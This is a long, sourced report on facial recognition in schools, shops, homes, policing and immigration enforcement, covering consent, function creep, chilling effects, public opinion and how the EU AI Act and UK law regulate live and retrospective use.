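The Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used a camera for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils as they entered a classroom. Software compared their faces with pictures the school had taken beforehand. The school kept the data in a locked cupboard, on a computer with no internet connection. Guardians gave explicit consent, and pupils could choose the old register instead.

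The school board had reasonable grounds for using the cameras. Swedish schools must tell a guardian, normally on the same day, if a pupil is absent without a valid excuse, and checks had found errors in the manual register. The board also said that taking the register took ten minutes a lesson and that the cameras would save 17,280 hours a year. That estimate seems high, since it implies more than 100,000 lessons a year at one school, and ten minutes for a class of 22 is about 27 seconds per pupil.

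The Swedish data protection authority fined the board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, in August 2019. It was the authority's first fine under the EU's data protection law, according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). According to the full decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the signatures were not valid consent because pupils depend on the school for their grades, student funding and chances of further study or work, so they cannot refuse freely. The authority accepted that families can consent to some things at school, such as photographs for an electronic school directory, but attendance checks are compulsory and matter greatly to the pupil.

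The authority also found the cameras disproportionate, because a school can take attendance in less intrusive ways. Valid consent would therefore not have made the trial lawful. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine in 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

A pupil who refused to take part would have been telling the people who grade her that she objected to their project. She would also have needed another way into the classroom, because a camera above the door has to examine every face that passes to find the enrolled ones. Both points count against the objection that the authority overruled 22 families who had apparently made an informed choice and lost nothing by it.

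### The gates of two French lycées

In December 2018 the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two lycées (upper secondary schools), Ampère in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. The gates were meant to help staff keep intruders out and to shorten queues. The region intended to enrol only pupils who signed a consent form, or whose guardians signed for them.

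The trial never began. In October 2019 the CNIL advised that the gates were neither necessary nor proportionate when a school could check badges. The administrative court in Marseille annulled the region's decision in February 2020, partly because the region had no power to decide how schools control their entrances. The judges also held that a signed form could not guarantee free consent from pupils under the school's authority, and that the region had not shown why badges would be inadequate.

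The security argument is serious because a stolen badge can let a stranger in. But the gates would have recognised only pupils who volunteered. Everyone else would still have needed a badge or a member of staff to let them through, and a stranger could have tried to get in the same way.

### Lunch at Chelmer Valley

Chelmer Valley High School, in Essex, has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18. Pupils had paid for lunch by fingerprint since 2016, and in March 2023 the school switched to facial recognition. Schools usually adopt the technology to shorten queues. It also means pupils don't need to carry cards or cash, which can be lost or stolen. Cashless payment can also hide which children receive free meals, but swipe cards do this just as well.

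The school enrolled every pupil whose parents had not opted out. The ICO's *Reprimand* (2024) calls this "assumed consent" and explains that it was invalid because consent needs an affirmative action, and failing to return a form is not one. Most of the pupils were competent to decide for themselves, but the school had given the choice only to their parents. It had not consulted the parents, the pupils or its own data protection officer.

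In November 2023 the school began asking pupils for explicit consent, which the regulator welcomed. The regulator reprimanded the school, but did not fine it, for the formal breach of failing to assess the risks before it started using facial recognition. It focused on that breach because a proper assessment would have exposed the problem with consent.

The British and Swedish regulators applied almost the same definition of consent. Part of the difference in outcome comes from what each school wanted to use facial recognition for. A school must know who is in class, so a pupil can't avoid the attendance check, but it can sell her lunch without recognising her face. A pupil at a till can also choose to use a card without a camera scanning her first.

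Valid consent would not make facial recognition necessary in a school. The Department for Education now advises that facial recognition will often be inappropriate for lunch payments, because schools have more proportionate options. The department also advises that live facial recognition is not appropriate in schools.

### New York's ban

Privacy International notes that New York State has banned facial recognition in schools. The ban grew out of a dispute in Lockport, a small city near Niagara Falls. In January 2020 its school district switched on cameras that compared faces with a watchlist, which included sex offenders and other people the district had barred from its buildings. The software also scanned for guns. After a series of school shootings, the district wanted a few extra minutes' warning of an attack.

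Lockport did not require consent for the scans, and a security system of this kind could hardly work if it did, because dangerous visitors would opt out. Some parents objected and went to court. The state suspended the technology in schools at the end of 2020, and its education commissioner banned it in September 2023 after a state study of the risks to privacy and civil rights. The study also cast doubt on the safety benefit, because most school shooters have been current pupils. Such pupils would not be on a school's watchlist unless the school already had a reason to exclude them.

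The ban applies even if every family agrees. This limits choice, since pupils cannot use facial recognition to pay for lunch even if they want to, but it also means that no school has to prove that thousands of consent forms were signed freely. Districts may still decide whether to use other biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers.

### Karnataka: a scan before the midday meal

Karnataka, a state in southern India, has taken the opposite course. In June 2025 its education minister announced facial recognition attendance for more than 5.2 million pupils. Within days, after protests about privacy, the education department denied having any such plan, according to Shivani's *Karnataka scraps facial recognition plan for govt school attendance* (2025). But in February 2026 the department ordered schools to use the technology, according to Bhatkallys' *Karnataka govt makes face recognition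 attendance compulsory in schools* (2026). By September a state minister said that government schools already had it and that Bengaluru's municipal schools should adopt it too, according to Sahil Online's *بنگلورو کے بلدیاتی اسکولوں میں چہرہ شناسی حاضری نظام نافذ کرنے کی ہدایت*.

The state wants to save teachers' time and find children who often miss school. Officials told the Deccan Herald that a teacher could record a class of 50 with a phone in seconds. They also want to stop fraud in the free midday meal scheme, in which schools can claim food for absent pupils by reporting them as present. The Kannada-language newspaper Udayavani (2026) reports three scans a day for this purpose, and the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) says that teachers who submit false figures will face action. Preventing the theft of food from poor children is a good reason to act. The system is also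 cheap, at 21.6 million rupees, or about four rupees a pupil.

The facial recognition scans do not rest on consent. *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges* (Sundararajan, 2026) reports that they are compulsory in government and state-aided schools, so a parent's signature would mean little even if a school asked for one. A mother in Sindhanur told Shivani in 2025 that parents "were never consulted". She worried that a child whose face did not scan properly would be marked absent and miss out on benefits.

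Privacy International may overstate the system's role when it describes a child's lunch as now "conditional on a face scan". The system is linked to the database that verifies who receives meals, but a cook could still feed a child whose scan had failed, and a teacher could correct the record. India's Ministry of Education says that every eligible child is entitled to a hot meal on each school day, and that it has not told any state to make facial recognition a condition. But even if only 1% of scans failed, about 52,000 children would be affected each time, or roughly one in every school.

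Kishwar and Goyal (2026), in *Automating Exclusion*, ask governments to guarantee a way to claim food without the technology, give people a legal remedy if the system excludes them, and publish refusal rates. These safeguards would protect access to meals, but not the choice of whether to be scanned. Karnataka could also check for fraud without identifying anyone. An inspector who arrives unannounced and counts 140 children at a school that has claimed 200 meals has evidence of fraud. Inspectors cost more than software and some take bribes, but the scans subject children to identification in order to catch adults suspected of fraud.

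### Shops that scan their customers

Entering a shop might seem closer to consent than walking down a street, because a shopper can in theory go elsewhere, but shoppers can't choose to avoid facial recognition if they don't know about it. Between 2018 and 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings used it at 63 stores to compare every customer, including children, with a list of people whom the company linked to violence, threats or theft. If a customer did not match anyone on the list, the system deleted their data within a few thousandths of a second. Most customers did not know about the system until the consumer group Choice exposed it in 2022.

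In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting sensitive information without consent, no matter how briefly it kept the information. Bunnings replied that a small group of repeat offenders caused most of the incidents in its stores and that its staff faced violence. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly agreed with the company. It held that Bunnings did not need consent, because the law makes an exception when an organisation reasonably believes it must collect the data to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity. But it upheld the finding that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the collection.

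The tribunal did not say that customers consent by walking in. Its reasoning resembles the argument for police powers, except that a company decides who goes on the list. The purpose of the scanning matters greatly. In 2025 Kind also ruled against Kmart, which had scanned customers to catch people making fraudulent refund claims, a much less serious problem than assaults on staff.

According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without informing customers, and told its staff not to reveal it. Its watchlist contained many poor-quality images, and the software produced thousands of false matches, disproportionately in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

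In December 2023 the Commission announced an order that banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any software developed from them. If the company resumed using the technology after that, it would have to notify people it added to a watchlist and investigate their complaints. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended a limited pilot years earlier. It closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a warning to other retailers. The Commission's main charge was that Rite Aid had failed to prevent foreseeable harm. Consent forms would have done little to address this, since customers would not agree to have their children searched by mistake.

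### Doorbells and glasses

Private individuals can do something similar with home cameras. Amazon added a feature called Familiar Faces to its Ring doorbells in the United States in December 2025. Owners who switch it on can name up to 50 people, and alerts can then identify those people at the door instead of reporting an unknown visitor. Ring says it deletes unnamed faces after 30 days. Google's Nest cameras have had a similar feature for years. These features are useful to a parent at work who wants to know that her son is home from school.

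The owner consents to all this, but the visitors do not. To recognise the son, the software must also examine the face of the friend who walked home with him, whose parents may never learn of it. Ring left the feature out in Illinois, where a biometric privacy law requires written consent, and in Texas and Portland, Oregon. That suggests companies can comply with such laws when the penalties are high enough. The devices also record sound. In 2021 a judge in Oxford ruled for a woman whose neighbour had installed Ring devices, partly because they could pick up conversations well beyond his property.

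A sign at the door does not warn people about cameras in other visitors' smart glasses. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a computer. Their program searched for the faces on PimEyes, a public face search engine, used a language model to gather names from the results, and found home addresses and relatives on other websites. The students did not release the program, but they built it from products that anyone could buy. PimEyes had said in 2023 that it would block searches for children's faces, but such a block depends on software correctly estimating that a 15-year-old, for example, is under 18.

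Meta's glasses did not identify strangers on their own at that time. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the company planned to add facial recognition under the name "Name Tag", and was considering whether to limit it to people the wearer already knew on Meta's services or to include strangers with public accounts. Glasses that supply names could greatly help blind people and people with dementia who no longer recognise their grandchildren. A version that recognised only people who had agreed to it would keep most of that benefit, but it would still have to scan everyone else to find them.

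Meta's glasses have a small light on the frame that shows when they are recording. A child in a playground who didn't want to be recorded would have to notice the light, know what it meant, and be confident enough to tell an adult to stop.

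## Expansion beyond the stated purpose, and effects on people not being sought

Opponents of facial recognition expect function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those that first justified it. They predict that governments will install cameras to find murderers and missing children, then use them against nuisance, petty theft and visa breaches. Events since 2019 support much of this prediction, although some limits have held.

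### Children on police watchlists

In December 2025, Wilding and Dathan counted 1,600 appearances by under-18s on British watchlists, but some children may have been counted more than once. The Metropolitan Police gave figures for only nine of their hundreds of deployments since 2022. Those nine watchlists contained an average of 105 under-18s each, more than half of the total. South Wales Police reported 632 under-18s since 2022, Bedfordshire 22 and Hampshire eight, while Essex and Suffolk could not give a number. Wilding and Dathan infer from the London average that the Metropolitan Police may have listed thousands of children overall, though any repeat appearances would reduce that number too.

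The forces explained in general terms why they list children. South Wales Police said they include only high-risk missing children and those wanted on a warrant or for high-risk offences. Six of the children on their lists were under 13. Bedfordshire Police said they consider only children wanted for the most serious arrestable offences. The Metropolitan Police said that under-18s make up less than 1% of their watchlists, that an authorising officer must approve their inclusion, and that they had listed nobody under 13.

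No force said how many of the children were missing and how many were suspects. Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, said she was "deeply concerned" and questioned why the police needed to list children at all. Three days after the investigation appeared, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave Parliament a written answer to a question about the guidance (*Police*, 2025). She said that watchlists may include missing children and must suit a specific policing objective, but she gave no figures. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked the Home Secretary about her plans for listing children, according to Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report*.

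This is only partial evidence of function creep. Police guidance has long allowed forces to list suspects, and a 16-year-old wanted for a stabbing may be a danger to other children. But ministers and police chiefs promote the cameras as a way to rescue children, while the only outcome for children that London's police have counted is arrests, with at least six children aged 13 to 16 arrested in a 12-month period after facial recognition alerts. Any force could answer de Souza by publishing how many children it listed for their own safety, and how many as suspects, in each deployment.

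### Council cameras and antisocial behaviour

Two councils in the north of England now run live facial recognition partly to deal with antisocial behaviour, a much less serious problem than the ones police usually cite. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports that Preston has enabled it on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. Neither council consulted the public first.

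Preston's figure makes its system sound larger than it is. All 130 cameras have the software, but the council says that only one, which is indoors, has a watchlist, made up of people it has banned from the town hall. That camera is in the office where residents go for help with benefits and other problems, so someone on the list may be there because they need money for food.

North Tyneside comes much closer to what opponents predicted. It uses watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. A council document lists the purposes as detecting crime, searching for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity", a phrase that could cover almost anyone. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, where a child cannot avoid them by taking another route because they are between her front door and the street.

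The councils set up facial recognition themselves rather than taking over a system built to catch murderers. Many new security cameras come with facial recognition already installed, along with software for detecting weapons or aggressive behaviour, and the buyer chooses which functions to switch on. A council can therefore start recognising faces without a new purchase that might attract attention. Outsiders may struggle to find out which councils have done so. Three other councils told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not.

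### From one ferry port to transport hubs

British immigration enforcement is a better example of a single programme growing. In November 2025 the Home Office announced a "time-limited" trial of live facial recognition at one port. According to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025), the port was Holyhead in north Wales, the main entry point for ferry passengers from the Republic of Ireland, and two police forces provided the staff and equipment. The trial aimed to find people returning in breach of a deportation order. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement*, a paper on the legal basis, calls this use a "precision tactic".

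By February 2026 the Home Office had rewritten the policy to cover a "port or ports". In October it published a version that also allowed administrative uses, in cases that officials do not treat as crimes, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the department was considering cameras at transport hubs and public events. Harkness's *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (2026) adds that the cameras would also be used to look for people who had overstayed their visas. The Holyhead trial had led to three arrests in nine days.

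A government is entitled to enforce its immigration law, and the October policy has real safeguards that require officials to justify each use, restrict the watchlist and never act on an alert alone. Still, the programme went from one port to plans for stations and public events in about a year, without a parliamentary vote on facial recognition. Harkness also found that the documents describing the wider plans were no longer on the government's website by 5 November, the day after newspapers reported them.

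The expansion could also affect people who are in the country legally. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, points to past errors in the digital visa records that officials may use to compile watchlists. If a mother's record wrongly shows that her visa has expired, officers could stop her at a station in front of her children, even if the facial recognition system identified her correctly.

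Photographs can also be used for purposes other than the one they were taken for. Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* reports that British police have searched the national passport database with facial recognition since 2019, and that Big Brother Watch found a sharp rise in these searches. Parents who send in a photograph for their child's passport are unlikely to expect police to search it.

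### An American teenager on a bicycle

In autumn 2025, masked federal immigration agents stopped two teenagers riding bicycles near a high school in Illinois. One of them said he was 16 and an American citizen, but he did not have his school identity card with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes the lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago that gives this account.

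The agents' app, Mobile Fortify, draws on a system that the government normally uses to check travellers' faces when they enter or leave the United States, according to the news site 404 Media. An internal document reported by Common Dreams states that people cannot decline the scan and that the government keeps the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years. If the agent scanned the boy, the government could keep his picture until he is 31.

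The technology then spread to other agencies. In November 2025 the border agency released a similar app for local police who help with immigration enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. A coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked the federal government to end all such scanning in the street.

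Agents have also used facial recognition on people who were only watching them. McCray Jones's *ICE Already Knew Her Name* describes a woman in Minneapolis who was observing an immigration operation from her car. An agent she had never met greeted her by name and told her that he was using facial recognition. Supporters of the app can argue that quick identification lets citizens go sooner once agents have stopped them, which may be true, but this does not explain why an agent needed to identify a woman in a parked car.

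### Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires had the kind of narrow rule that many British reformers want. Its live recognition system, which started in April 2019 in and around underground stations, was allowed to search only for people with arrest warrants in the national wanted-persons database. The city's legislature wrote this limit into law, according to CELS (2022), an Argentine human rights group that challenged the system in court.

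Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* (2020) examined 28 versions of the database from 2017 to 2020 and found that the government had added at least 166 children, most of them 16 or 17. The most common accusation was theft, made against 63 of them. The government published their names and identity numbers online, although international standards protect the privacy of children accused of crimes. One entry listed a three-year-old as wanted for aggravated robbery. The city denied using its cameras to look for children, saying incorrectly that the database contained none.

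The system was also likely to confuse children with one another. The city had tested it only on adult employees. Its reference pictures came from the population registry. Argentine children have to renew their identity cards only between the ages of 5 and 8 and again at 14 or 15, so a 13-year-old's picture could be eight years old. Human Rights Watch calculated from US government tests of the supplier's software that the software falsely matched children aged 10 to 16 six times as often as adults aged 24 to 40. MercoPress (2020) reported that no child was yet known to have been arrested.

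The lawsuit revealed that the city had gone far beyond its own rule. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the city had requested biometric data from the population registry about ten million times, although the wanted list held fewer than 40,000 people, a ratio of at least 250 requests per wanted person. Routine updates might explain some of the repetition, but an examination of the system also found that the city had loaded data on 15,459 people who were not on the wanted list. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had requested the data of the country's vice-president 226 times and the president's 76 times, and had also looked up journalists and human rights activists.

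The city's breach of a clear limit is the strongest evidence for the opponents' prediction. It is also evidence that clear limits are useful, because without one the judges would have had nothing to compare the 15,459 names with.

### Six days in custody

In July 2019 the Buenos Aires system flagged Guillermo Ibarrola at a railway station. The police arrested him for a robbery in Bahía Blanca, hundreds of kilometres away. The real suspect was another man with the same name, and somebody had entered the wrong identity number in the wanted-persons database. Ibarrola spent six days in custody before officials admitted the mistake.

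The software made no error. The city used identity numbers to fetch pictures from the population registry, so the system had been given Ibarrola's picture to match. His arrest would count as a success in an accuracy test. Preventing this kind of injustice requires someone to check the warrant, because better recognition would still produce the match, and an officer who compared the two pictures would only confirm that they show the same man.

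Ibarrola lost far more than most people whom the cameras wrongly flag. Shaun Thompson, for example, lost about half an hour in London. In August 2026 a Sainsbury's supermarket in London paused its facial recognition after a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting. Such incidents are rare compared with the number of faces scanned, but an average doesn't show that a few people lose days while nearly everyone else loses nothing.

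### Limits that held

A court suspended the Buenos Aires system in 2022, and it was still suspended when Amnesty International published its study in August 2026. That is a long time for a limit to last when the government wants the technology. But the city has kept its cameras and bought more cameras and drones, so it could restart the system quickly if the courts allowed it.

Other programmes have ended or shrunk. Flock dropped its plan to detect distressed human voices, a French court stopped the microphones in Orléans, and New York State banned facial recognition in schools. In each case the pressure came from outside the operator. Rules that an operator sets for itself can also last, but they are easier to drop when they become inconvenient. The Metropolitan Police, for example, say they have kept children under 13 off their lists.

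Britain's national police leaders ordered a higher match threshold to reduce bias in facial recognition searches of stored photographs, but police forces objected and got the order reversed, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The police who wanted more matches also controlled the threshold.

The planned British law might make such expansion harder. The Home Office says a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using facial recognition, and that police would need reason to believe wanted people might be in the area. The Home Office also intends the law to cover "other public bodies". That could bring council cameras under proper control, or give councils a clear legal power they now lack. The outcome depends largely on whether the law lists antisocial behaviour among the permitted purposes.

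### Does being watched change behaviour?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, activists, pensioners and young people. Some went to fewer protests because they feared being identified or facing reprisals later. Activists planned more cautiously, journalists worried about exposing their sources, and people said less on social media.

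The interviews are good evidence that such effects exist, but not of how common they are, because 21 people with these backgrounds do not represent a city. They also cannot separate the effects of the cameras from those of other things that frightened people, such as the police breaking up protests by force. The city's live recognition system was already suspended, although the national government had bought other facial recognition software. People can evidently feel watched without knowing which systems are running. A government can also make the threat explicit, as Hungary did with a law that lets police use facial recognition on people at banned assemblies.

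A much larger survey found a weaker effect. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) drew a random sample from a panel in England and Wales and received 3,920 usable answers, a response rate of 40%. It asked whether people would still enter a public area if they knew that police were using live facial recognition there. Of those who answered, 67% said it would make no difference, 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time in it, 4% would stay away completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities and people aged 16 to 34 were more likely than others to say they might stay away.

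These answers describe intentions, which can overstate or understate how much people would change their behaviour. Someone who dislikes the police may say they would avoid an area and then shop there anyway. Others who say the cameras make no difference may be thinking of a trip to the supermarket, and might answer differently about a visit to a sexual health clinic or a political meeting. The researchers asked only about "a particular public area", so we can learn little from their figures about the places where anonymity matters most.

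Records of what people actually did are more convincing. A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views had been rising, but they fell abruptly by about a fifth or more and then kept declining. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so this looks like a real chilling effect, though changing public interest in terrorism could account for part of it. The study also concerns people reading online, who may react differently from people walking past a camera.

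Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues came closer to physical surveillance in a Finnish experiment published in 2012. They installed cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households for six months and also logged computer and phone use. The 12 participants changed their habits to protect some of their privacy, for example by moving certain activities out of the house, and most grew used to the equipment after about three months. People who have stopped noticing a microphone may also have stopped protecting themselves from it, although supporters of cameras may find the adjustment reassuring. The study was small and included only people who had agreed to take part.

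Evidence about children is thinner and mostly concerns monitoring of their computers. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights campaign group, 58% of pupils said they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew somebody was monitoring them. This restraint may be welcome if a pupil decides not to post a threat, but it may also stop a boy from asking for help with depression or finding out whether he is gay. The survey cannot show which happened more often, or whether a camera in a corridor has the same effect as software on a laptop.

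Police could measure the effect on public spaces by counting people rather than asking their opinion. They could park a van with a clearly visible sign in a high street on randomly chosen days, and compare how many people pass on those days and on similar days without the van. British Transport Police could count how many travellers take the marked routes around their cameras. To learn about teenagers, researchers could compare attendance at a nearby youth club or clinic on days with and without the van, using totals that identify nobody.

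### What the public accepts

Support for police use of facial recognition is broad but conditional. In the Home Office survey, 64% were in favour and 11% opposed. Asked about particular uses, 97% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to search stored images for a suspect, 91% to use live cameras to find vulnerable people, 88% to use them to find suspects, and 84% to identify people with a phone app. Respondents were told that live cameras scan the faces of passers-by. Far fewer thought any of these uses was always acceptable, from 36% for searches of stored images down to 17% for the phone app.

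Where the police put the cameras also made a large difference.

| Place | Share who find live facial recognition acceptable there |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Protests | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Public parks | 45% |
| Schools | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

North Tyneside's cameras in housing blocks are therefore in one of the least popular types of location and serve one of the least popular purposes, although the survey asked about police use, and people might view a council's use differently. By contrast, 64% of respondents accepted cameras at protests, where Liberty wants a complete ban. Majority support is a weak argument for using cameras there, because protesters are often a minority and the right to protest exists partly to protect them.

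Other research found similar views. In Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, a study for the data protection regulator, people were most comfortable with the technology being used to find missing people (78%). In the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026), most of the 36 participants across three London groups supported more police technology on certain conditions. The Home Office concluded from its survey, its consultation and a public dialogue with under-represented groups that people supported a specific law but disagreed about what it should contain.

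The wording of a poll question can make the public look keener on facial recognition or more worried about it. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* reports a 2026 poll of 2,000 adults, paid for by a biometrics company. In it, 57% saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state and 54% agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry about it, so at least a tenth of respondents held both views.

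In the Home Office survey, 8% of respondents first said that police should never use live cameras to find suspects, but more than half of them then accepted the cameras for murder cases, and only 3% of all respondents rejected them for every offence. Accepting the cameras for murder cases means assuming that the permission would stay limited to those cases. Respondents were not sure that it would, since their most common concern, which 68% of them chose, was that somebody would misuse or hack the technology.

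## The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If the Metropolitan Police wanted to use live facial recognition to find people accused of dropping litter, it could rewrite its own policy to allow this, although a court might then strike the policy down. Before a police force in an EU country could do the same, the European Parliament and the member governments would have to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which they adopted in 2024.

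The EU's AI Act bans live facial recognition by the police except for a few serious purposes. Britain has no statute specifically on facial recognition, though the government has promised one. Police there rely on general powers, national guidance and their own policies. Police in both places must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights. People can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights under the convention once they have tried their national courts.

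### What the AI Act bans

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of the Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, divides it into four elements. The ban applies only if all four are present.

| Element | Meaning | An example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Software identifies people without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database | A traveller uses a passport gate that checks her face against her own passport |
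| Real time | The comparison happens at once or without significant delay | Detectives search last week's footage |
| Publicly accessible space | An undetermined number of people can enter, whoever owns the place | An office that only staff can enter |
| Law enforcement purposes | The police, or somebody acting for them, are dealing with crime or threats to public security | A shop looks for shoplifters on its own behalf |

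Scanning faces on a London high street from a police van meets all four elements of the ban, so it would be illegal in any EU country that is bound by the ban and has not passed a law permitting such scanning.

Police cannot avoid the ban by delaying the pictures for a minute, because the Act treats a trivial delay as real time. The ban also covers private land that is open to the public. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police cameras in a shopping mall. A school corridor open only to pupils and staff is probably not a publicly accessible space. EDRi objects that the Act also leaves out borders and migration detention centres.

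The ban covers voices and ways of walking as well as faces. A police microphone that identified speakers in the street could fall under it, but one that only detected screams would not. These readings are based on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which do not bind the courts.

### The exceptions

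A member state may allow live use for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack. The third is to let police look for people suspected or convicted of certain crimes. The crime must be one of 16 types listed in an annex, which include murder, rape, kidnapping and the sexual exploitation of children, and it must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

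Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual", according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. A court can therefore approve a search for one named girl, but a police force looking for every missing child in the country at once would have to justify each name. London's usual watchlist of about 16,000 people would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

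The AI Act's list of permitted purposes leaves out some uses that could protect children. Officers in Denmark Hill found a registered sex offender with a six-year-old girl because they were using cameras to look for registered offenders in general. The Act has no exception for checking whether offenders are obeying court orders. An EU police force could have searched for the man this way if it suspected him of a listed crime, but not merely to check on him.

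In *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas criticise the exceptions because the listed crimes have no common European definition, so scanning a crowd for a suspect could be legal in one country and illegal in the next. They also doubt that the word "targeted" restricts police much when officers fear an attack but do not know who is planning it. This objection is weaker for missing children, because police know whom they are looking for.

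A search for a runaway can fall outside the ban. Some countries treat missing-person inquiries as administrative rather than criminal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in those countries the search has no law enforcement purpose, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs it instead. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless they consent or another exception applies. A missing child's safety might justify processing her own data, but it is harder to justify processing the data of thousands of passers-by, so police would probably still need a national law.

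### What police must do first

The Bundesnetzagentur explains that live facial recognition covered by an exception in the AI Act is legal only if a national law meeting the Act's conditions permits it. Without such a law, even a live search for an abducted six-year-old is illegal.

In a country with such a law, a police force must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The assessment covers who will pass the cameras, how long and how often the force will use them, what could go wrong, and how staff will supervise the software and handle complaints. The force must also register the system in an EU database, although Giannini and Tas complain that the public cannot see the entries for police systems.

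Each use then needs approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The police must present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and the approval must limit the time, place and people sought. They must notify two regulators afterwards. They may not arrest someone, or make any other decision that harms a person's legal position, solely because the software reported a match.

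In an emergency the police may start without approval, provided they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission accepts starting without approval only where getting it first is "effectively and objectively impossible".

Under the emergency rule, a force can use the system before getting approval or registering it, but it must first assess the effect on rights. A force that has never done an assessment therefore cannot lawfully start using the system as soon as a child disappears. Forces can act faster if they have already assessed a similar case, because the Act allows them to rely on that assessment. The Forum expected a further obstacle because the Commission had not yet published the template for these assessments.

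### Which countries have passed a law

Member states have legislated piecemeal. The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live facial recognition searches, with a judge's approval, for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat. Police in Frankfurt began using the power around the main railway station in July 2025. Hesse was among the first to use the Act's loopholes, although EDRi had seen signs of political support in Germany for closing them.

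Other countries had general rules that are probably not enough to authorise police use of biometric data. Giannini and Tas reported in late 2024 that Italy and the Netherlands had simply copied the EU's general rule on such use into national law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers a copied rule too imprecise to authorise such use.

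The ban does not bind Denmark and only partly binds Ireland, because both have special arrangements under the EU treaties on police and justice matters. The other member states may pass stricter laws than the Act, including a complete ban.

EU rules will make it easier to see who is using live facial recognition. Member states that pass laws allowing it must notify the Commission within 30 days, and the Commission must publish annual reports. The Commission's reporting template for national authorities must cover how many requests judges or independent authorities decided, and the outcomes. Britain has no comparable figures because its police approve their own deployments.

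### Recorded footage, phones and shops

The ban does not apply to retrospective facial recognition. Article 26(10) sets looser rules for it, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted offender must ask a judge or an administrative authority for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time, for example by searching for the face of a man filmed during a robbery.

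The approval rule mentions only suspects and convicted people. Detectives therefore do not appear to need a judge's approval under the Act to search recorded footage for a missing child, although the search must be for a specific missing person. The evidence supports this reasonably well, because searches of stored photographs have the best record of finding children.

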